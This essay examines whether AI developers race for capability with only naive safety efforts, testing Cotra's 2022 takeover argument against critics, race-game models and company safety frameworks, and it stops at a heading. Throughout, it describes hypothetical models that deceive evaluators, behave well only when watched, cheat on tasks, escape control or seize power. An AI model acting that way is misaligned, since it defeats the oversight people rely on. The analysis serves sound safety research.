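# Do AI developers race for capability with only naive safety efforts? A 2022 premise tested against the record

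## What the 2022 argument assumes about developers

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems permanently seize control from humans, by force or otherwise. Its likelihood depends partly on whether the usual ways of training a powerful model produce one that would seize control if it could. It also depends on how far developers push capability, whether they would ever stop, and what precautions they take. Arguments about takeover tend to stall over what people would do. When someone describes how a powerful model might turn on its makers, someone else replies that nobody would build such a model, or that everyone would react at the first sign of trouble.

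In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. By transformative AI she meant AI able to speed up science and technology so much that the world changes radically. She argued that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold. One is technical. The other two are that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can and that they take only simple precautions against takeover. Companies' policies, budgets and decisions since 2022 provide evidence about whether they behave this way.

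### Magma, Alex and baseline training

The argument takes the form of a story about an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do everything a scientist can do from a desk, including looking things up, writing code, sending emails, using design software and training other models. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward strengthens the behavior that earned it. The tasks range from mathematics puzzles and chess to software and business advice. Some rewards come from human judges and others from automatic scores, such as the result of a game.

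Cotra called this recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks". It can be called baseline training for short, because developers had already used every ingredient by 2022. They had used next-word prediction to produce the language model GPT-3, imitation as an early step in training the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and feedback from human raters to teach models to follow instructions. She thought a team with a big enough network, enough computing power and the money to hire many raters could plausibly start on something like Alex right away.

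Once Alex passes Magma's safety tests, Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. The copies improve chips, software and themselves, and the people at Magma lose track of what is going on. Eventually a takeover becomes Alex's best way to secure high rewards, or nearly anything else that training might have led it to pursue.

Cotra knew the story was too neat. She supposed one giant training run, a clean break between laboratory and deployment, and a world that AI had not yet changed much, and she often pictured it happening in the late 2020s. What she actually expected was slower progress, more specialized models, and continuous training with no real line between releasing one model and training the next. More realism would not change her conclusion, she thought, unless it changed one of the three assumptions. In close paraphrase, they are:

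- Racing forward: AI companies aggressively try to train the most powerful and world-changing models they can, and they do not pause before the point at which those models could defeat all of humanity combined, if the models were so inclined.
- Baseline training scales far: the same recipe, with larger models and harder tasks, eventually yields models that advance frontier science on their own and go on getting more powerful.
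- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on making their models behave safely in day-to-day situations, but they are not "especially vigilant" about takeover and take only the most basic and obvious steps against it.

### Racing forward

The assumption has two parts, one about effort and one about restraint. Cotra supposed that Magma wants a model that can plan creatively toward long-term goals, not just imitate people or excel in a narrow field. Magma designs training tasks to instill this ability because a model that plans well is worth more. On restraint, she supposed only that Magma doesn't stop improving its models before they reach the dangerous level. The assumption doesn't require recklessness or any particular motive. It fits a company that has never thought about takeover, and it equally fits one whose leaders fear takeover but build quickly because they trust their rivals even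 less.

One of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Cotra reported that many safety researchers were hoping or planning for companies to press on until they reached a "dangerous zone" and then to pause and become more careful. A company with that plan would look just like Magma until it paused. Outsiders can follow a company's spending and pace fairly well, and these would be good evidence of how hard it was pushing, but poor evidence of whether it would later hold back.

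Cotra was "substantially less optimistic" than those researchers. If enormously powerful systems are possible, she expected someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to build them, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. Unless it had an arbitrarily large lead, a company that shut down its own model for good would probably see another company deploy a similar, perhaps more dangerous one. The potential benefits, such as help with curing diseases and cutting carbon emissions, would add to the pressure. The models could also speed up AI research, which would leave less time for each decision. Cotra thought people across the world might coordinate to be more careful, but she expected this to take a lot of preparation and to be much more likely if they first agreed about the risk.

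### Naive safety effort

Magma has a real safety program. Its staff do not want Alex to lie, steal from customers, break the law or promote extremism, and its leaders want the model to meet acceptable standards of safety and ethics before they deploy it. Cotra expected the program to achieve its aims and remove the great majority of safety problems unrelated to takeover, such as prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm, and costly blunders like deleting an entire codebase. People at Magma could deploy Alex sincerely believing that they were acting responsibly.

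Cotra's argument is often paraphrased as saying that companies do only what makes their products look good, which is harsher than what she wrote because it understates the safety effort and adds a motive. The paraphrase has some basis in her observation that everyday safety problems stand in the way of a commercially and politically viable model. A company that cared only about sales would therefore do roughly what Magma does. But a conscientious company would do the same if its leaders thought takeover improbable, or thought that the methods that fix other safety problems would fix this one. Her impression was that many researchers and executives did not see a high probability of takeover in this scenario, or had not made their views clear to her.

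To test the assumption, we have to ask whether a company does anything substantial about AI takeover in particular. Hard and honest work on misinformation is not evidence against the assumption, because Cotra conceded at the outset that companies would do such work. The assumption can also hold even if a company's leaders aren't cynical.

The harsher version is closer to a later story by her colleague Holden Karnofsky. His *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* imagines a world that prepares little in advance, where companies need some level of safety to sell their products, and they deal with problems as they surface. Customer-service models give false information or unsafe advice, or say something offensive. The companies train them to stop, the problems become much rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Years later, far more capable models are caught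 faking research data and stealing money, and the companies respond in the same way. One character points to a chart showing a steep drop in the frequency of incidents. Another replies that the models may only be getting better at avoiding detection.

### A conditional argument and a forecast

Cotra adopted the two assumptions about developers to see what happens when nobody makes a special effort, and therefore what a special effort would have to accomplish, "not because I believe they are true". In the comments under the copy of *Without specific countermeasures* on the forum LessWrong, she wrote that she was assuming the most naive strategy for the purposes of the post, not because she thought it was what would happen. She also put her own probability of doom from AI at "something like 25%", well below the better-than-even odds of takeover she gave under the three assumptions.

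Those two figures are compatible because they belong to different kinds of claim. Let T stand for takeover and A for the state of affairs in which all three assumptions hold. The post is an argument that P(T | A), the probability of takeover given the assumptions, is above one half. A forecast is a figure for P(T), with nothing given:

P(T) = P(T | A) × P(A) + P(T | not A) × P(not A)

If "doom" means roughly the same thing as takeover, her figures put an upper limit on P(A), because P(T | A) × P(A) cannot exceed 0.25. With P(T | A) above 0.5, P(A) must be below 0.5; if P(T | A) were 0.8, P(A) could be at most about 0.31. So she cannot have thought it likely that all three assumptions would hold. This is not an estimate of how careless she expected developers to be, since she might have doubted only the technical assumption, and a round number in a comment thread is weak evidence.

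If one of the assumptions about developers turns out to be false, the conditional argument still holds, because it only claims what would happen if the assumptions were true. But it no longer applies directly to the real world. The forecast also changes, though perhaps by less than one would hope. The first product drops out, leaving P(T | not A), for which the post gives no figure. "Not A" covers both a company that stops for ten years and a company that adds one modest precaution to Magma's program, so how far the forecast falls depends on what developers do instead of what Cotra assumed. Similarly, the objection that her assumptions are a strawman has some force against a forecast but very little against the conditional.

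She did, however, write that the racing assumption might end up being accurate, and that the naive-safety-effort assumption might then be "effectively accurate" too, because the least cautious developers would move ahead of everyone else. The assumption as first stated is about AI companies in general, but in this form it is only about whichever developer reaches the dangerous level first. If four of five frontier companies took elaborate measures against takeover, but the fifth took none and got there first, the assumption would still hold in this form, and the precautions of the other four would not be a counterexample.

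That reasoning depends on conditions that may not hold. The careless company has to be close enough behind to overtake the careful ones, and the careful ones have to either lose time by being careful or decline to use their lead to hold the others back. Still, the reasoning makes the difference in caution between the most and least cautious developers relevant evidence about the assumption, along with the average level of caution.

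Cotra left it to Karnofsky to relax the assumptions. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) kept Magma and kept baseline training as the route to transformative AI. He supposed that Magma has good reason to think it can get there within a year, and that it has between six months and two years for special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. This drops the assumption of naive safety effort but only weakens the racing assumption. Magma faces both what he called action risk, the danger that its own model takes over, and inaction risk, the danger that a less careful company goes ahead while Magma holds back.

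Karnofsky's Magma takes many precautions that Cotra's does not. It tries never to reward a model for deceiving its judges. It trains the model to handle situations unlike any it has met, patches weaknesses that a hostile model could exploit, and keeps checking whether these measures work, so that it can argue for an industry-wide slowdown if they don't. Karnofsky concluded that the risk was serious but not inevitable, and that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it. He listed the caution of the key actors among the uncertain factors that seemed most important to him. He has since gone to work for one of those actors, the AI developer Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

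### How naive safety work proceeds

Magma aims for behavioral safety, meaning that the model acts acceptably in every situation its developers can observe or test. Cotra described Magma's routine for achieving this and said companies already used broadly the same one on their commercial products.

Raters try to reward honest and helpful behavior and penalize the rest, while researchers monitor the training. If the researchers notice that Alex gives deceptive answers to certain questions, they guess at the cause and change something. They might add training examples that offer an explicit opportunity to deceive, with a penalty for taking it, broaden the training data in the hope of covering the problem indirectly, or tell the raters to punish deception more heavily. They train Alex again with the new data or rewards, then test it on opportunities to deceive that they had kept out of the training,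 to see whether the behavior is gone. They keep monitoring in case it returns.

Cotra expected the routine to work in the sense that Magma's researchers would eventually be unable to devise a test that showed Alex behaving badly. She worried that both an honest model and a model that behaves well wherever it might be caught would reach that point. A company that accepts a clean test record as sufficient cannot tell the two apart, and that makes its safety effort naive, more than any idleness or bad faith does.

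The baseline consists of six measures that developers were already applying in 2022 or could have applied with very little adaptation. Cotra's *Appendices* (2022) discusses each measure and gives an objection to it.

Magma can pay for better feedback from raters who know more and think for longer, but Alex can learn to please even the best panel of judges Magma can hire. Magma can also change the instructions, such as by asking Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would, but Alex may then act out what ordinary people imagine such a person to be. Finally, Magma can require Alex to justify its actions. That should work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can easily settle a question, and much less well in economics or policy, where persuasive arguments and correct ones often differ.

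Magma can also make the training more varied. Cotra cited an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow in training, and the agent learned to pursue yellow things. Gems of many colors would probably have taught it to pursue gems. But she doubted that variety would make a capable model forget that people were training and scoring it. In adversarial training, researchers stage a temptation, such as an apparent chance to hack the website where raters enter their scores, and penalize the model for giving in. A model that knows things about computer security that no human knows could still recognize some opportunities as too obscure to be a trap. Magma can also go back and replace a mistaken reward with a large penalty, but Cotra predicted that this would mostly teach a model to be patient.

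The same appendices contain seven "non-baseline" ideas that might help more:

- Find a different way of training, with strong reasons to believe that it avoids the problem even for arbitrarily powerful models.
- Train only models that are too weak to take control, and use their advice to remove the remaining danger, whether by solving the technical problem or by working out how to institute strong international bans.
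- Use adversarial training against takeover itself: fool a model into thinking that a takeover is possible, and select against models that go for it. Other models would probably have to help find inputs convincing enough.
- Understand the inside of a model well enough to select for the right motives, or to read its intentions before deciding whether to deploy it.
- Train human raters to resist manipulation, and have them reward honest procedure more than good results.
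- Tighten computer security inside the company, so that a moderately powerful model has a harder time reaching its own rewards.
- Set several different kinds of model against one another during deployment, with some predicting signs of a coming takeover and others earning rewards for exposing takeover plans.

Some of what real companies do is hard to place on these lists. Adversarial training appears on both, targeting ordinary misconduct in one and an apparent chance to take over in the other, so a company's statement that it "does adversarial testing" doesn't show which version it uses. Security is also hard to place. Companies protect their systems against thieves and competitors anyway, so the measure counts only to the extent that it also protects against the company's own models. And a company that trained only models too weak to take control would contradict both the racing-forward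 assumption and the naive one, so the two are less independent than they look.

Cotra defined the baseline by what developers regularly did in 2022, and she admitted that its boundary was fuzzy. Advanced versions of debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge, fell outside it, while simple relatives of such methods were already starting to enter ordinary practice. Redrawing the baseline every year would always count whatever companies commonly do as basic, so the assumption could never fail. Holding the 2022 lists fixed avoids this problem but has a drawback, since a method can spread everywhere and still be too weak for the models of its day. The *Appendices* also set a stricter standard. If humanity avoids takeover, Cotra wrote there, it will be because people became worried enough about scaling up baseline training to switch to another strategy designed to reduce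 the risk. By that standard, adding a handful of extra measures to an unchanged training recipe would not be enough.

### What would count as evidence

Some of the relevant conduct cannot be observed yet. A pause contradicts the racing-forward assumption only if it comes before models could defeat humanity, so while models remain below that level, a developer that has not yet paused has not confirmed the assumption. A developer also might not know when it was getting close. Cotra pointed out that nobody can safely make civilization vulnerable to a model just to see what it does, and a sufficiently capable model might recognize an imitation of that situation. She expected optimists and pessimists to keep drawing opposite conclusions from the same test results, perhaps for years, under strong pressure to interpret them favorably.

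The table applies her wording to conduct that outsiders could in principle check. As the third row shows, an assumption can also be too optimistic if companies do less than Magma.

| What Cotra assumed | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it | What stays hidden while models are too weak to defeat humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing forward: companies push capability as hard as they can | Training the strongest general model that money and chips allow; building in long-term planning and research skill | Keeping models well below what the company could build; choosing narrow or limited systems instead | Very little |
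| Racing forward: no pause before the dangerous level | Dropping a promise to pause; carrying on after a model reaches a danger level the company itself set | Stopping training, at real cost, because safeguards are not ready; a binding agreement among rivals | Whether anyone stops in time, and whether they would recognize the moment |
| Naive safety effort: substantial work on everyday safety | Steady work on harmful, false or erratic behavior | Neglect of everyday safety | Very little |
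| Naive safety effort: only basic steps against takeover | Reliance on the six baseline measures; treating clean tests as sufficient | Non-baseline measures, aimed at takeover, that change how the company trains or what it releases | Whether the measures work on a model with a real opportunity, and whether companies keep them up when a rival is close behind |

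## Whether companies have reason to be this careless

People who reject takeover stories often object first to the company. They see Magma as a strawman, a foolish company invented so that it can fail. It has enough talent to build the most powerful technology in history, yet it never takes the most important precautions. Real companies, they argue, employ engineers who test things, and have to worry about losing customers and being sued.

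The charge of carelessness mainly concerns the naive-safety-effort assumption. People who doubt the racing-forward assumption tend to argue instead that a company which understood the danger would gain nothing by developing powerful AI first.

Three versions of the strawman charge are aimed at arguments like Cotra's, though none was a response to her. The psychologist Steven Pinker made his before she published. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. *AI Alignment is the Default*, by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), responds to AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the models for safety research. Some of these critics' points fit Cotra's argument better than others.

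### Engineers clever enough to build it

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be so foolish as to give it control of the world without testing it. In a letter that the blog Why Evolution Is True published in January 2019, he wrote that people who spread fear of AI imagine outlandish technologies "without obvious safeguards" and then point out that we must have safeguards. He was referring to the thought experiment of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He thought nobody would build such a machine, because nobody builds complex technology to achieve one goal regardless of the consequences, and he noted that even his food processor has a safety guard.

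Magma tests Alex and doesn't train it for a single goal, so this objection better fits a story in which the developer forgets to test. The food processor is also a weaker comparison than it looks, because its designers know where the blade is and what it does to fingers, while Magma's engineers cannot see why Alex passes their tests. Even a very competent company can lack that knowledge.

Pinker's broader complaint does apply to Cotra's argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes a 2023 dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania in which Pinker said that people who worry about AI string together one dubious assumption after another until they are far beyond anything in experience. Cotra's conclusion does need three assumptions to hold at once. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 34%. They probably aren't independent,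 because a company in a hurry has less time for precautions. If racing raised the chance of a naive safety effort to 90%, the combined chance would be 44%. Pinker's point is therefore a reason to doubt a confident forecast of takeover, but not Cotra's conditional argument.

A variant of the charge is that careless companies will also be bad at building AI, so they will fall behind and their carelessness won't matter. In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even the more cautious companies are reckless. That claim about the companies' record needs its own evidence. A simpler answer is that a company can be skilled at running a huge training run without mishap and still not worry about what the resulting model might do in ten years. Competition selects strongly for that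 skill, but it is much less clear that it selects for that kind of worry.

### What customers and courts can see

Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had earlier argued that companies usually have to give customers what they want or lose them to competitors, and that laws and regulations also constrain them. He thought these pressures were already shaping commercial models such as GPT-4 and saw no strong reason to expect them to stop when models become more general. If he is right, the moral character of a developer's leaders matters much less than people in AI safety tend to suppose.

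His argument was about whose values AI systems will serve. He assumed that someone would solve the technical problems of alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, so his argument cannot show that the market will solve them. He also acknowledged that training and running models is cheaper at a very large scale, which may leave only a few companies at the frontier and make it harder for customers to punish any of them.

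The usual reply is that markets reward the safety that buyers can see, and Cotra's assumption already grants that much.

A race model from 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, gives a rough idea of how much depends on exposure. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has two teams dividing a fixed market in each round in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety moves faster, but there is some chance that customers find out, and then it earns nothing that round. Suppose that ignoring safety doubles a team's speed. Against a careful rival it takes two-thirds of the market instead of half, so carelessness pays in that round as long as the chance of exposure is below one in four. Once the chance of exposure passes one half, no gain in speed is worth it. (This leaves out any disaster, and it also leaves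 out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which favor the careless team.)

Barnett's argument is strong for the kinds of faults that customers complain about, because those are almost certain to be exposed. But a model that would seize control only when it could succeed might give customers nothing to complain about until then, so the fault at issue here has almost no chance of being exposed earlier.

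Courts have the same problem, and they can award damages only after a company has done harm. After an AI takeover, there might be no court left to award them. A regulator can act earlier, but it needs a way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and it can't see the model's motives any better than the developer can.

### Whether patching is enough

Decker goes further than Barnett. He holds that alignment research is capabilities research, because a model that does what people want is more useful than one that does not. He sees no categorical difference between training a model to write code that solves a problem and training it not to kill everyone. He compares AI safety to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why airplanes crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and that kind of crash becomes rare. Engineers also test in advance, add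 redundancy and watch for deviations, but they don't spend time on the safety of kinds of aircraft that nobody has built.

Barnett and colleagues use history to argue for the same method. They point out that language models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, observing problems and patching them, without a great theoretical discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try, because a method has to work the first time a model is strong enough to take over. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between a powerless system and one that can easily take over the world. They place Microsoft near the middle of that range, because nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't conquer the world. They argue that AI systems would also pass through this middle range, where people would see problems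 and correct them.

These arguments fit poorly with the strawman charge, because the routine that Decker and Barnett's group recommend is very close to the one Cotra gave Magma. They dispute that behaving like Magma is careless, but they don't deny that companies will do it. If they are right, the naive-safety-effort assumption could accurately describe every company in the industry and there would still be little to fear from it.

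Scott Alexander answered Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a parable. Decker falls into Hell, where slow, rather dim demons enslave him. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he soon stops doing either. The roughly ten thousand demons now plan to make ten million copies of Decker and his friends and give them all super-strength. None of the demons has considered that a slave might obey because he is weak. When Decker asks how they expect to stay in charge, one says they will beat whichever copies cause trouble, because that has always worked. Another says they can only learn to control strong slaves by experimenting on strong slaves. A third relies on insurance, since premiums will rise for any trader whose slaves misbehave.

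Decker would dispute the parable's premise that Alex had human wants before the training began. Alexander expected this objection and argued that nobody knows in detail what punishing a behavior changes inside a model. A child punished for stealing cookies might learn to respect other people's property, to fear his parents, or to avoid getting caught. If developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks that are sometimes impossible, and penalize only the cheating they detect, they favor the last of these. He conceded that in some research, bad habits that models pick up from flawed tasks don't seem to spread immediately to very different situations. He therefore worried less about a single badly made test than about the overall pressure of training.

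The aviation comparison assumes that errors develop in the same way whether or not anyone is looking for them. Metal fatigue does, so a falling number of cracks is good evidence of a sounder engine. If a model's errors are like this, patching will work for powerful models about as well as it has for weak ones. But if a model behaves differently when it is watched, a falling number of incidents is no better evidence of safety than the chart in Karnofsky's story. The middle range that Barnett and colleagues count on would then help only if models in that range misbehaved visibly. Cotra was pessimistic, noting that a model that plays along in training is generalizing well, so the problem should grow as models improve, whereas most everyday safety problems shrink.

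### How hard companies will try

Two researchers who took AI risk seriously argued over the market incentive a year before Cotra wrote. In March 2021 Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a set of stories in which companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems and competition gradually displaces human interests. In the comments, he said he would give other researchers different advice if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He didn't expect that, given how the economy and the industry work, so he thought additional people should study how multiple AI systems and their owners can cooperate.

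Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, answered that the companies in Critch's story are trying to align their systems and failing. He agreed that people would eventually work on the problem, but said that few were doing so then and that a field cannot grow very fast without people who already know what they are doing, so the effort might come too late if AI progressed quickly. He added that buyers would be fairly happy with many misaligned systems if the systems seemed to do a good job, kept the board content and passed the best audits people could understand. Commercial incentives might therefore produce less alignment than safety requires.

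Both of them expected companies to make a serious safety effort, but they disagreed about how far it would go under ordinary commercial pressure. The company Christiano describes, which satisfies its auditors, is more or less Magma. This suggests that one can accept nearly everything the critics say about incentives and still reach the naive-safety-effort assumption.

Later writers have been more pessimistic about companies' safety efforts. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, argued that if transformative AI arrives soon, companies probably won't produce arguments that outsiders could audit and that show their systems pose minimal risk, because the technical work and security are hard and competitors are close. His colleague Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, gave figures for the standard that such companies would fail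 to meet. A developer following that standard would want less than a 1% chance that its models escape in their first year of use, and less than a 5% chance even if the models try hard to escape.

*Ten people on the inside* is mainly about a much worse case, in which a company only claims to take the risk seriously, but ten of its employees actually do. They have little influence, so they can do only what the company finds less trouble to tolerate than to forbid. Their measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. They also have to avoid disrupting other teams' work, because the company will reverse any measure that does. Shlegeris thought they could still reduce the risk substantially.

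Some of his readers thought this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone's work unchanged, and that the ten would be lucky to get 0.3% of the computing power. The one exception this reader could imagine was monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact. Shlegeris has since described the problem as mostly a lack of willingness. He says researchers have a list of perhaps 40 measures that would probably remove much of the danger, and none seems very hard, but he has sharply lowered his estimate of how many of these measures companies will find the time or the will to adopt.

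At Redwood Research, Shlegeris works on safety techniques that require little sacrifice from developers, so his own work would be especially valuable in the world he describes. His account is still useful because it describes a developer more careful than Magma but less careful than the company Pinker has in mind. A developer that monitors its models after the fact has gone beyond the most basic steps against takeover, so Cotra's assumption, read strictly, is false of it. But it has done so only where the step required almost no sacrifice, and it may behave just as she assumed when a precaution requires a large one.

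### A race between careful teams

The discussion so far covers how much safety a company would choose without competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out the effect of a close rival on that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

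Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leading team is ahead of the next by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can get in front only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, and it would then succeed with a probability of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it overtakes only if

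s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or total safety if D/e is more than 1. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses s = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. The second team would then have to drop every precaution just to tie. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. The second team could now win by cutting its safety to about 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win, so it has no reason to cut. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would remove the risk.

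The teams in the model know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, and no outcome is worse for them than a disaster. The model therefore includes Pinker's observation that competent people do not want a catastrophe, and it can still produce an 80% risk. The formula also fits Decker's point that only a company with market power can delay a release to fix problems. He concluded that slowing the leaders down is unwise because it lets others catch up, which makes D smaller in the formula.

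Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A low μ means that teams differ little in skill compared with what they can gain by cutting safety, and as μ approaches zero the teams take no precautions at all. At μ = 0.6, the average lead in a race between two teams is 0.2, and their formulas give these risks of disaster:

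| Number of teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 88% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 76% | 80% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more information. A team that doesn't know where it stands might already be winning, and cutting safety could spoil a race it would have won anyway. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can even make the race safer, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

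The percentages shouldn't be read as estimates, because nobody knows how to measure D or e for real companies, and the linear trade-off between safety and speed is an assumption that keeps the algebra simple.

### What the race model leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can stop. The most cautious team can only choose total safety and probably lose to another team, which then builds the AI. The paper thus assumes racing forward and derives something like a weak safety effort from it. This result supports Cotra's suspicion that racing would make the naive-safety-effort assumption effectively accurate, but it is not evidence that companies will race.

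They listed some other omissions themselves, such as teams that dislike some rivals more than others and uncertainty about how safe a project is. LessWrong readers pointed out two more to Armstrong. The model has no regulator, and it leaves out the possibility that a system needs some safety to work at all. The second point is a limited version of Decker's argument. If the first half of all precautions makes the product better, no company saves time by skipping them, and companies can gain time only by skipping the rest. That would rule out the worst outcomes in the table, but companies could still compete by skipping precautions that customers do not notice.

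It also matters who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong's group set every team's payoff to zero in a disaster, so it hurts them all equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe harms a country equally whoever causes it, that harm doesn't affect the country's choice between going first and going second, so the country chooses based on its fear of being second.

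Some figures in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggest that companies can have reason to be careless even if the harm falls only on the careless, as it does in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two players who are always safe earn 59 each, and two who are always unsafe earn 68 each. When a safe player faces an unsafe one, the safe player earns 5.4 and the unsafe player 121.6. An unsafe player loses everything if disaster strikes. With these payoffs, two safe players both have a reason to stay safe only if the chance of disaster is above about 51%, and neither of two unsafe players gains by switching to safety alone until the chance reaches about 92%. Different payoffs would move these thresholds, but the example shows that a company could knowingly accept a very large chance of its own ruin if the prize for winning is big enough.

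In more recent models, a company can slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed. If the hazard is low, both race permanently. At intermediate levels there are two stable outcomes, because each firm holds back if it expects the other to and races if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research and greater patience make holding back easier to sustain, but racing remains a stable outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a high enough risk rules out permanent racing, while hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. The result on hidden capabilities seems to conflict with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. The results probably differ because firms trying to hold back together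 need to know that nobody is cheating, whereas the teams in the 2013 model had no such arrangement to protect.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in the racer's own interest. Advocates of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The paper argues that they overestimate what the winner gets and overlook that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The payoffs in the 2013 model give this some support. Two teams at maximum enmity that don't yet know which is ahead can each expect a payoff of 0.5 if both promise total safety, but only 0.1 if they race and the winner's AI is 20% safe. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement. Without one, the team that turned out to be behind would have a strong reason to break its promise.

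Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model, argued in the discussion under Critch's stories that governments might do the enforcing. He wrote that the great powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, that they are few enough to bargain with one another, and that they are far enough ahead of everyone else to give up a good deal of speed. His argument assumed that their AI advisers would warn them honestly of what was coming, which already requires a fair amount of success at alignment. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control over AI this century until humanity died out.

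All these models assume that firms know how large the hazard is, but real companies have to act on a guess. If the leaders of two companies believe the danger of takeover is in the range where racing is the only stable outcome, they will race, even if the true danger is high enough that better-informed leaders would have held back. This can happen even if the leaders are conscientious, have excellent engineers, and test their AI models for everything they consider likely to go wrong.

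## Written safety policies and the promise to pause

In 2022 no leading AI developer had published rules for when it would hold a model back. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these safety frameworks, the companies list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and say what they will do if they find them. Cotra's Magma has no such document. If the frameworks bind the companies that wrote them, they count against both of her assumptions about developers, because they address some ways of losing control of a model and their early versions included promises to stop.

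### Threshold, test, safeguard, consequence

A developer writing a safety framework first sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. It then chooses tests that show whether a model is near the threshold, and safeguards that a model at the threshold must have. Finally, it decides what to do if the safeguards aren't ready, such as delaying release or halting training.

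Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it. Anthropic first activated these safeguards in May 2025. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the earlier versions had pushed it to build better classifiers.

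The tests are the weakest part of the scheme. Anthropic's newer models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a good score did not show that a novice with the model could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results are unlikely to do that.

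Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for uncertainty by setting an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

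A commitment to pause is the part of a safety policy that matters most for testing the assumption that developers race forward. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight include conditions for halting development and twelve include provisions for updating the policy.

### What the first versions promised

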